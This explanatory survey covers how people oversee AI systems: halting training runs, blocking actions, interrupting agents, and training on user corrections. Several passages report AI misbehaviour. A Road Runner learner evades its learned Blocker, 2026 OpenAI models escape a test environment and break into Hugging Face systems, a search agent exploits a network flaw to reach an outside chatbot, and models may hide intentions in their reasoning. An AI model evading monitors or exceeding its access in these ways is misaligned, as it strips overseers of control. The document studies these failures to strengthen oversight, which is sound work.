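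Only one real non-expert tried the method, on ten cases with GPT-5. The scores rose as that person answered more questions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much better the person did than they would have in an ordinary conversation.

One published exchange with this person concerns a tool for monitoring website speed. The system asked how sensitive the tool's alerts should be, what should count as "slow", and which regions to cover. The person answered "recommended" to the first two questions and chose global coverage for the third. The finished document left out the programming interface and the command-line tool in the hidden requirements.

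A person who accepts a recommendation may agree with it or may have no opinion. If they nearly always accept, their answers are predictable and carry very little information, however many questions the system asks. Zhou and colleagues warn that the method can amplify an early misunderstanding, and they don't intend it for safety-critical work. A developer who uses something similar for agents should track how often people accept the defaults and, after each topic, let them raise anything the system hasn't asked about.

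## The power to stop, block or take over

An overseer can give detailed, well-timed feedback and still be unable to prevent what happens next. If the kitchen robot is about to set a bag of flour on a lit burner, a low score may teach it to keep flour away from burners in future, but this bag still catches fire. Preventing the fire takes a power to intervene, and overseers can have four such powers:

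| Power | In the kitchen | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Halting training | The developer stops updating the robot's policy | Robots already at work keep the policy they have |
| Blocking an action | The overseer keeps the robot from putting the flour on the burner | The robot carries on and may try again |
| Interrupting a run | The overseer makes the robot stand still | The cake is unfinished, and the policy is the same as before |
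| Taking over | The overseer moves the flour and finishes the cake | The policy, unless the developer trains on what the overseer did |

People often have one of these powers without the others. A developer who can halt training may be unable to reach an agent already working on a customer's computer, and a customer who interrupts that agent doesn't affect the developer's training run. Blocking is the hardest to time because it has to come before the harmful action, while halting or interrupting too late to stop one action can still prevent later ones.

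A label can only affect later actions, and even that depends on the training procedure working as intended. However quickly it arrives, it does not stop or block the current action or let a person take over.

### The reversed reward

In one of OpenAI's 2019 training runs, labelers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation of an excerpt from a book. OpenAI instructed them to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. The language model was supposed to maximize r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), the reward model's score minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

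While reorganizing their code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The combined effect was that the model maximized

−r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Training pushed the model toward text with the lowest scores while keeping it close to natural English. If the reward model gave a cheerful sentence 2 points, a gloomy one −1 and an explicit one −4, training treated those scores as −2, 1 and 4. The model soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

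Ziegler and colleagues write that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets factory workers stop the assembly line, could have prevented this if any labeler had been able to use it. Their suggestion assumes that labelers were seeing the model's current outputs, in which case a labeler who kept working could have watched them get worse. But labelers lacked the authority to stop the run, and a written complaint wouldn't have helped much while everyone who could act on it was asleep.

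Better or faster labels could even have done harm. Each accurate choice made the reward model better at identifying text people found offensive, and the reversed sign meant that training rewarded such text. A stop cord would have worked because it bypasses the reward calculation.

A cord also depends on labelers recognizing a problem and being willing to act on it. The problem here was obvious to any reader, but labelers liked the copied summaries from the same project and wouldn't have pulled a cord over them. Labelers might also hesitate to halt an expensive run on their own judgment, so a developer could have one pull wake a researcher and several pulls within a few minutes stop the run.

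### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used a two-phase method that let a person block individual actions while a learner was still unskilled. They wanted the learner to master a game without making a single catastrophic mistake, which is impossible with ordinary trial and error because the learner has to make a mistake to find out that it is one.

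In the first, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game:

1. The learner proposed an action.
2. If the action was acceptable, the person let it through. If it would cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one.
3. After a blocked action, the learner received a penalty instead of its usual reward.
4. Software recorded the situation, the proposed action and whether the person had blocked it.

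After about four and a half hours, the researchers used these records to train a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed. They set it to err on the side of blocking safe actions, since letting through even one unsafe action would defeat the purpose.

Losing an Atari game harms nobody, so the researchers had to declare certain events catastrophic:

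| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. But the test was easy in one important way, because the two overseers could avert every catastrophe with a last-moment correction. They had both co-written the paper, and they needed no skill at the games. A fatal mistake made hundreds of frames before its consequences would have been much harder to spot.

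#### Penalties without blocking

Saunders and colleagues also tested what happens when the learner gets the penalty but nobody blocks the action. This is the closest the literature comes to a direct comparison between a label and a veto. In Pong, the learner never completely stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty was immediate and larger than anything it could gain by playing on.

In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Once the learner avoided the forbidden zone, it rarely experienced the consequences of entering it, and further training gradually erased what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. Learners with a Blocker also kept attempting catastrophic actions, about once in a hundred games, but the Blocker caught every attempt. The attempts stopped when the researchers turned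 off further learning and had the learner always take the action it gave the highest probability.

A penalty can make a dangerous action rare, but it can't guarantee that the action won't return while the system is still learning. A block works even if the system forgets what it learned from earlier penalties.

#### Getting past the Blocker

The game Road Runner showed the weakness of handing the veto to a model. Players score points for eating birdseed while a coyote chases them. A learner that dies at exactly the right moment can repeat part of the first level, where it scores more than on the second. It therefore has a reason to die, and the Blocker, the model with the veto, is there to prevent those deaths.

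An early version of the Blocker worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The learner had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A person watching live would surely have noticed a bird standing in a corner until it died, but by then the person had stopped watching.

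### What constant watching costs

The obvious fix is to keep the person there. Saunders and colleagues give a formula for how long that takes if the aim is to collect enough examples for a reliable Blocker:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to see, and ρ (rho) is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was about 4.4 hours.

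ρ was low because the learner kept entering the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the learner had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples used to teach a model to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen would have taken 9.6 million seconds. That is 111 days of continuous watching, or more than a year of eight-hour shifts. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a learner might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall off, the researchers estimate that a human would have to watch for at least a year.

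The safer a system becomes, the more hours a person has to watch for each mistake they catch. Agents increase those hours further because their actions take longer to judge. Suppose one in 10,000 of a coding agent's actions is seriously harmful and a person needs ten seconds to check each action. The person would need about 3,300 hours, or some 20 months of full-time work, to see 120 harmful actions, and would spend nearly all of that time approving harmless ones.

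Saunders and colleagues suggest letting the person take breaks while the learner is far from danger and calling them back when it enters an unfamiliar situation. This could save most of the person's time, but the alarm that calls them back would have to catch every new kind of catastrophe, so safety would depend on the alarm's reliability instead of the Blocker's.

### Taking over the task

Blocking an action requires only a safe substitute for it, but to take over, a person has to be able to do the work and understand the situation the system has got into. Someone who takes over from a coding agent after forty minutes has to understand forty minutes of changes that they didn't make.

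Robotics researchers have turned human takeovers into a training method, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) traces several versions. DAgger asks an expert what they would have done in situations the learner reached, so the expert can correct the policy but can't take control. HG-DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger uses estimates of novelty and risk to decide when to switch control. RLIF treats each intervention as a negative reward, so the learner can learn from it even if the person is a mediocre operator.

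These methods reconnect intervention with learning, whereas a coding agent usually doesn't learn from a user's correction. But most of them leave one person to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* transfers all three jobs to a second learned system, which also returns control to the robot, and keeps human takeover as a fallback. This should reduce the person's workload considerably. But the person then steps in rarely, with less recent practice, and probably in the situations that the second system handled worst.

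### Halting runs at OpenAI in 2026

The researchers in 2019 could have stopped their run, but they were asleep. By 2026, OpenAI had monitors running around the clock, yet stopping a run could still take hours.

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had separately been trying out a model built for long tasks and paused internal access after it failed in ways that tests before deployment had missed. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that OpenAI would pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

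OpenAI also set time limits for responding to worrying activity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting it. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they have to pause the run.

On September 20, an agent training on search tasks exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's report, as relayed by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the monitor detected the behavior within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. That was far too slow under the August rules, unless staff at first believed it was a false alarm. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) lists an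 alert that didn't lead to the expected stop among OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent layers of network blocking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the resulting safeguards, including a central halt for research jobs. The halt, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes in more detail, stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

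The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how the halt works:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks it as terminated.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the servers check its permission and refuse.

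The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers store permissions briefly instead of checking them at every request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until it works again. 日本時事新聞 adds that the halt works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop into their own program.

This is a much better way to stop a job than the labelers of 2019 had, but the 35 seconds begin only once someone or something has decided to stop it. In the September case, most of the delay came between the alert and the halt. If the monitor had stopped the job automatically, the agent would have had at most about 15 and a half minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. Nearly all of that would have been detection time, which a faster shutdown can't shorten. OpenAI now stops such jobs automatically when monitoring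 detects that a model has reached the internet.

Sometimes nobody notices what an agent did until long after the run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes several cases in which agents reached real systems during tests. Staff found these cases only when they scanned stored transcripts in July and August 2026, and one dated from January.

Developers can also make stopping the default. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, training stops unless someone gives good reasons to continue, even if nobody has proved that something is wrong. The protection this gives depends on who reviews the documents and whether they can refuse to let the run continue.

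### When agents act faster than people can react

A serious objection to live intervention is that human reactions are too slow. Saunders and colleagues accept this for inherently fast tasks, since their method only works if a person has time to step in. Computer tasks can be slowed down, but training may then take too long.

Large groups of agents widen the gap. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If each of 10,000 agents acts once every ten seconds, they take 1,000 actions per second, or 35,000 during a 35-second halt. A person could not review even the first 1,000 in that time.

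Automatic halts can work at the agents' speed, but one of their weaknesses is false alarms. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, as with the trained Pong player, and a monitor wrongly flags one safe action in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms for every real one. That hardly matters if each alarm blocks one move of a paddle, but a developer who had to halt a major training run 100 times for nothing would soon raise the threshold or switch the monitor off. Automatically blocking single actions is therefore easier to sustain than automatically halting whole runs.

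The other weakness, which Road Runner exposed, is that a learner that gains from a forbidden action may find a version of it that the monitor misses. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also fail because the written reasoning doesn't always reflect what the model is doing. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told Fortune that the company had designed its training to minimize the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

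People also have more time to intervene if the agent's actions are easy to undo. If an agent moves files to a trash folder for a day instead of deleting them, its overseer has a day to restore them. Delaying an outgoing email by ten minutes leaves that long to cancel it. Sophie's undo function worked on the same principle.

An agent can wait for approval before taking actions that no one can undo. Suppose it takes 2,000 actions in an hour, of which 1,990 edit a copy of a project and ten send money or messages. At 30 seconds each, an overseer would need nearly 17 hours to approve them all, but only five minutes to approve the ten, and could check the edits afterwards. OpenAI uses a similar approach internally. It generally requires employees who work with its coding agent to use a feature called Auto-Review, which, according to 日本時事新聞, identifies potentially dangerous actions and refers them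 back to the user.

This makes it practical again for people to block actions, provided that the software sorts the actions correctly. Some sorting mistakes are hard to anticipate. Deleting an old backup can look routine, even though someone may need it later. The agent in September only sent questions to a chatbot, which may look harmless but can't be undone.

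## How people interrupt and steer AI agents at work

Asking people to approve only irreversible actions reduces how many decisions they face, but it offers no protection if they click "yes" without reading. Several companies and university groups have recorded how often people step in while an agent works, why they do it, and what they miss.

### Less approval, more interruption

At the time of Anthropic's February 2026 study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless users changed the settings. They could turn on full auto-approval, which let the agent carry on without asking, and still interrupt it whenever they liked. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.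 (A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user, until it stops or the user interrupts.)

As users gain experience, they approve less and interrupt more, which Anthropic sees as a single change of strategy. A new user who checks every action beforehand seldom needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but so are other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. The default settings pushed new users toward approving each step, so part of the change may just come from users adjusting the settings to their taste. The auto-approval figures also cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone in that group who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have differed from casual ones from the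 start.

Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions themselves, so they had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. These were common ones:

| Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
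| To change the requirements | 5% |

Some of the corrections in the top row surely prevented damage. But the table has no separate category for stopping a harmful action, so it doesn't show how often that happened.

Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled (again as judged by Claude). Staff may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes or because they noticed fewer. The higher success rate supports the first explanation, at least for mistakes that make a task fail. It is weaker evidence that harmful side effects also fell, because an agent can finish its task and still delete a file that someone needed.

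Anthropic also looked at agents its customers had built. People were involved in up to 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and up to 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

### Steering longer tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers longer tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents between January and July 2026. Among successfully completed tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

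Agents evidently still needed a lot of steering on long tasks. But the figure combines interventions that rescued a failing task with ones that added a preference to a task that was going well. It also doesn't show how many of these tasks would have succeeded without help.

People also have less time for each hour of agent work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent labor for every workday of human labor. Even if the researchers had done nothing but supervise, they could have given eight hours of an agent's work only about two hours and 35 minutes of attention.

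People seem to spend their attention mostly on deciding what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Each user message led to about ten actions. If users interrupt 9% of turns, they interrupt about once every 110 actions.

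*Atria Dawn* (2026) describes a similar division of labor between agents and the 56 people who used them to help develop a language model. In their 769 task records, agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people made most of the final decisions.

Leaving most execution decisions to the agent is sensible for ordinary productivity, but an agent can do harm while carrying out a good plan. Someone who approves "free up disk space" has made the planning decision. Choosing which folder to delete is an execution decision, and the agent makes about 80% of those.

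Knowing the subject seems to help people steer. When a session ran into trouble, such as failed tests or repeated attempts at the same thing, it still reached a verified success 15% of the time if Claude had rated the user an expert, compared with 4% for novices. Novices also gave up more often. In 19% of their troubled sessions, the task failed without the agent writing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. However, Claude based its ratings partly on whether the user corrected Claude or the reverse. Making good corrections in a session therefore helped a user get rated an expert, which makes the link between expertise and success less surprising.

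### When people step in

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people who each completed 20 tasks with a browser agent that they could pause or override. Ten were standard tasks given to everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the other ten. Tasks took less than two minutes on average. People took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a standard task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task they chose.

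People often stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing or was stuck in a loop. Others stepped in because they had discovered a preference. Someone might ask the agent to buy toothpaste, for example, and think of the brand only after seeing what the agent was doing. People also helped with things the agent couldn't handle, such as drop-down menus and the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

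Some participants stopped the agent before it made a mistake, especially one they couldn't undo. They tended to do this in tasks they had already repeated because of earlier errors. This is the clearest case of oversight in the data, and it depended on people having seen how the agent fails.

Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four styles. Hands-off users rarely intervened. Takeover users stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves, while collaborative users stepped in earlier, made a brief correction and handed control back. Hands-on users intervened often and traded control with the agent. The groups are small because the study had only 20 participants, but an agent that checks in at the same moments with everyone will probably annoy some users and leave others out.

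#### Predicting interventions

The researchers then trained models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. They report that this training raised accuracy by 61.4–63.4 percentage points, but the untrained models were very inaccurate. The best trained model was right 85.3% of the time. A program that always predicts "no intervention" would do exactly as well, because people intervened at only about one in seven test steps.

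The trained model was still more useful than that program because it caught some interventions. Its published scores imply that it caught 8 of the 37 in the test and raised 8 false alarms.

Guo and colleagues also built predictors of this kind into a live agent, which asked for help only when an intervention seemed likely. Sixteen people tried it and rated it on questions such as whether they felt in control and whether it saved time. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than earlier ratings of the older agent. Only four of the 16 had used both versions, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap.

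People can prefer an agent that interrupts them less even when they miss more of its mistakes. A system that fails to predict most user interventions is fine for giving users extra prompts, but they also need a way to step in without being prompted.

### Whether a correction gets through

An intervention also has to change what the agent does next. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this with simulated users on 165 web tasks. They first ran each task to count the agent's actions. They then replayed the run and, about 60% of the way through, inserted a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request or withdrew a condition.

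Claude Opus 4.5, which did best of the six models, completed 55% of the tasks after a message that added a requirement, compared with 13% without the message. The weakest model reached about 23%. Most of the improvement came within ten actions of the message. Each model failed only one to five tasks that it had completed without the message.

Opus may have failed some of the 45% because the tasks were too hard for it, rather than because it failed to follow the correction. The comparison runs can't rule this out, because the agents in them never received the full request. Newer models would probably do better. For oversight, it would be more useful to know what an agent does immediately after a correction. Adapting within ten actions is good enough for a shopping search, but not if the third action sends an email that the user has just asked it not to send.

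People may also stop correcting an agent that undoes their corrections. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers worked with an agent in Figma, a design program, and could watch each change appear on a shared canvas. All ten could anticipate the agent's next steps, and before it finished, five noticed that it had misunderstood the task. But the agent couldn't tell their edits from its own and sometimes misread or reversed them, so the designers held back even when they saw something they wanted to change.

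The researchers then built Cleo, an agent that tracks the person's edits and works out whether to change its plan in response or treat them as separate work. Twelve designers used it over two days. In 86 of 255 turns, or about 34%, they worked on the canvas at the same time as Cleo. Some edited an element to show a preference they had discovered only by seeing Cleo's draft. Others finished a part Cleo hadn't reached, or copied an unfinished piece and developed it separately.

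The two experiments differed in length as well as in the agent, so comparing them can't show how much Cleo's tracking increased intervention. An agent's design work is also unusually easy to follow. One designer said of the earlier agent, "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening." Few people could follow a coding agent's edits to 40 files that easily.

### Approving by habit

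Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve just as many, so the rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether users were reading the requests, Anthropic had to include one that they should refuse.

The study hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier rather than the user checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

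The testers also did worse in longer sessions, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The obvious explanation is that they became less vigilant, but some of the drop could also be because people who approve quickly get through more requests.

The testers had little reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. But even if people protecting their own files were three times as vigilant, they would still approve about 59% of such commands, so asking people to approve every step is a poor safeguard in a long session.

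By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans, so many new users no longer start out by approving each action the way new users in the February study did. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

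People are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Many of these rejections are presumably about taste rather than danger. Still, one decision about a plan can cover dozens of actions, so it is a better use of a person's attention than approving each action separately.

Answering an agent's questions also takes people's attention. In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such questions are useful when the agent needs an answer. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied five small models that often asked when they didn't need one. For instance, a model told to ship the draft addressed to Sam might ask which draft, though there was only one. Four of the five asked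 unnecessary questions in response to more than 80% of such clear requests.

Their measure of an overseer's burden is

B = (W + 2I) / N

where N is the number of runs, W the number that the overseer watched, and I the number in which they intervened. An overseer who watches 40 of 100 runs and intervenes in 20 has a burden of 0.8. If the agent improves and needs only 10 interventions, the burden falls to 0.6. But it also falls if the overseer simply watches fewer runs, because failures that nobody sees cost nothing in this formula. It is a reasonable measure of workload and a misleading measure of safety.

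### Mistakes that agents fix themselves

An overseer with limited attention shouldn't use it on mistakes the agent is about to correct. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recordings of agents at work. The agents fixed 725 of them without help, including 54.8% of errors in computer tasks such as editing spreadsheets and 32.8% of those in web tasks. The median recovery took two steps in computer tasks and three in web tasks, though the slowest took 78.

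The gap between the two kinds of task may be partly due to the models, since GPT-5 did all the web tasks and three other models did the computer tasks. Among those three, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65.9% of its errors, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fixing only some errors didn't help much. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, 18% of those in which they fixed some, and 21% of those in which they fixed none.

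These rates can help an overseer decide whether to wait. Let p be the chance that the agent fixes the error, h the cost if it doesn't, and c the cost of interrupting. Interrupting is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × h > c

Suppose p is 55% and an interruption takes two minutes. If the error would waste four minutes, waiting wastes 1.8 minutes on average, so the overseer should wait. If the error would waste an hour, waiting wastes 27 minutes on average, so the overseer should step in.

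This calculation fails when an error does immediate harm. Duan and colleagues count an error as fixed when it no longer blocks the task. An agent that emails the wrong customer and then the right one may have recovered by that definition, but the wrong customer still has the email. So a high recovery rate is a reason to wait only when someone can undo the mistake.

Duan and colleagues also trained a system to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will fix it. Depending on the agent's model, the system identified 59–75% of the errors that the agent didn't fix. An overseer who relied on it would mistakenly wait for the agent to fix the rest. The researchers didn't test any interventions, so they haven't shown that people who follow such predictions get better results.

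### Human and AI helpers

If people run out of attention, another AI model could watch the agent for them. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with four language models as tutors to a small language model working through brain teasers. In the main condition, which included 25 of the people, tutors read the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could step in once with a message.

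| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% of trials | 94% of trials |
| Average point at which they stepped in | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Stepped in when the student would have got it right | 37% | 72% |
| Messages that gave the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |

The models behaved similarly when the researchers told them to intervene only if it was truly necessary. They became far more selective when they could see the student's whole attempt and whether the answer was right, and never stepped in on brain teasers that the student had solved. The other 25 people also read the whole attempt first, but they still commented on 40% of the solved brain teasers, sometimes to offer praise or point out a flawed step.

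People held back in both this experiment and Anthropic's permission test, but with very different consequences. A student can learn from struggling with a puzzle, and a wrong answer does no harm, whereas holding back on a dangerous command lets it run. So tutoring is a poor guide to how early an overseer should interrupt an agent, especially since a simulated student doesn't get discouraged or lose interest. The models' habit of stepping in before they know whether anything is wrong would be a problem in either setting, because each needless interruption wastes time and makes the next one easier to ignore.

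### Measuring prevented harm

An agent can finish its tasks, and its users can be satisfied and correct it often, even if they miss the one action that mattered. Anthropic's permission test is the most relevant to oversight, because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous and could count the ones that people missed. But it tested a single decision in an artificial session, so it doesn't show whether someone watching an agent for an hour would notice it going wrong.

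In May and June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions that its safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated the severity of any harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

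That result favors auto mode, but users chose their own settings, and the flagging could distort the comparison. Suppose each mode had ten seriously harmful sessions, but the safety system flagged 150 manual sessions and 400 auto-mode sessions because blocked attempts also looked alarming. The share of flagged sessions that were seriously harmful would be 6.7% in manual mode and 2.5% in auto mode, even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions.

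A better study would give people work like their own on copies of real projects. It would randomly assign some to approve each step, some to watch and interrupt, and some to rely on an automatic check. The researchers would plant harmful actions in the agent's work, including some that look harmless until a later step, and let the consequences play out inside the copy. They would need to measure:

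- how many harmful actions people stopped before they took effect, and how severe the others were
- how long people took to notice a problem, and whether the agent obeyed when they intervened
- how many harmless actions people stopped
- how much of their time and attention it all took

In such a study, with one planted action per person, about 130 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a doubling of the catch rate from 14% to 28%.

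It would also have to measure what a person adds to the other safeguards. In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. It missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of those, or about 5%. But the testers were reviewing a long series of mostly routine requests. Someone who saw only the few actions that auto mode's classifier was unsure about might read each one far more carefully. Researchers could find out only by testing the person and the classifier together.

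## Training models on corrections from everyday use

A user's correction to a coding agent usually affects only that session and doesn't change the model. But developers' logs contain huge numbers of these corrections, from people who had just seen the model do something they didn't want.

Training on these corrections would let developers learn from what people say when they can do more than choose between two answers. But developers first have to turn a reply like "no, shorter" into a training signal, because it isn't a score, a comparison or an example of a good answer.

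### Learning from the user's next message

A model can often fix its answer once the user has complained. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this ability to train the model to answer as if it had already seen the complaint. They call the method SDPO, for "Self-Distillation Policy Optimization". Distillation means training one model to imitate another's probabilities, and here both are the same model, one of them with extra information. The method works like this:

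1. The model reads the conversation so far, x, and writes an answer, y, one token at a time.
2. The user replies with a message, o.
3. Software adds o to the original request, with a note telling the model to use this future message as guidance. The model doesn't write a new answer. It recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the old one.
4. The change in each token's probability becomes the training signal.

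For the token yᵢ, which follows the tokens y₍<ᵢ₎, the signal is

Aᵢ = log(π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎))

It is positive if the user's message makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they had asked for one word. With invented probabilities, the signals might be:

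| Token | Chance without the complaint | Chance with the complaint | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 80% | 84% | +0.05 |
| the comma | 70% | 7% | −2.30 |
| water | 90% | 60% | −0.41 |

Training then updates the model's policy with the formula COACH used, except that Aᵢ replaces the person's reaction f. Suppose that after "YES" the model can only add a comma or stop, and a single number θ controls the chance of a comma, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). With a step size of 0.5, θ changes by 0.5 × (−2.30) × (1 − 0.7), or about −0.35. The chance of a comma falls from 70% to 62%, so the next user who asks for one word is slightly more likely to get it.

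On average, this has the same effect as reducing

Σᵢ KL(π(· | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ π(· | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎))

where KL measures how far the original model's probabilities are from the better-informed model's. Training treats the better-informed probabilities as a fixed target during each update.

In COACH, the person judged the action directly, whereas in SDPO the person writes a sentence and the model infers what it implies about each word of its response. If the model misinterprets a complaint, or accepts a false one, it trains itself in the wrong direction.

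Messages unrelated to the answer mostly have little effect. When the user followed a request for an email with "What is 27\*4?", the signals were close to zero. But Kleine Buening and colleagues occasionally saw weakly positive signals after a change of subject, so a user who gives up on a bad answer and moves on may slightly reinforce it.

#### Results with real and simulated users

The researchers trained on about 14,000 real conversations, selected because they contained signs of feedback such as complaints or requests for changes. They also tried 14,000 conversations picked at random. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B, an open model:

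| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard math and coding requests | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but they required no labelers. They are also somewhat surprising, because older OpenAI models had written the answers in these conversations, so users were complaining about another model's mistakes. The improvement evidently didn't come from copying those answers, since training the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate them cut its score on general requests from 37.9 to 18.9, whereas SDPO raised it to 46.1.

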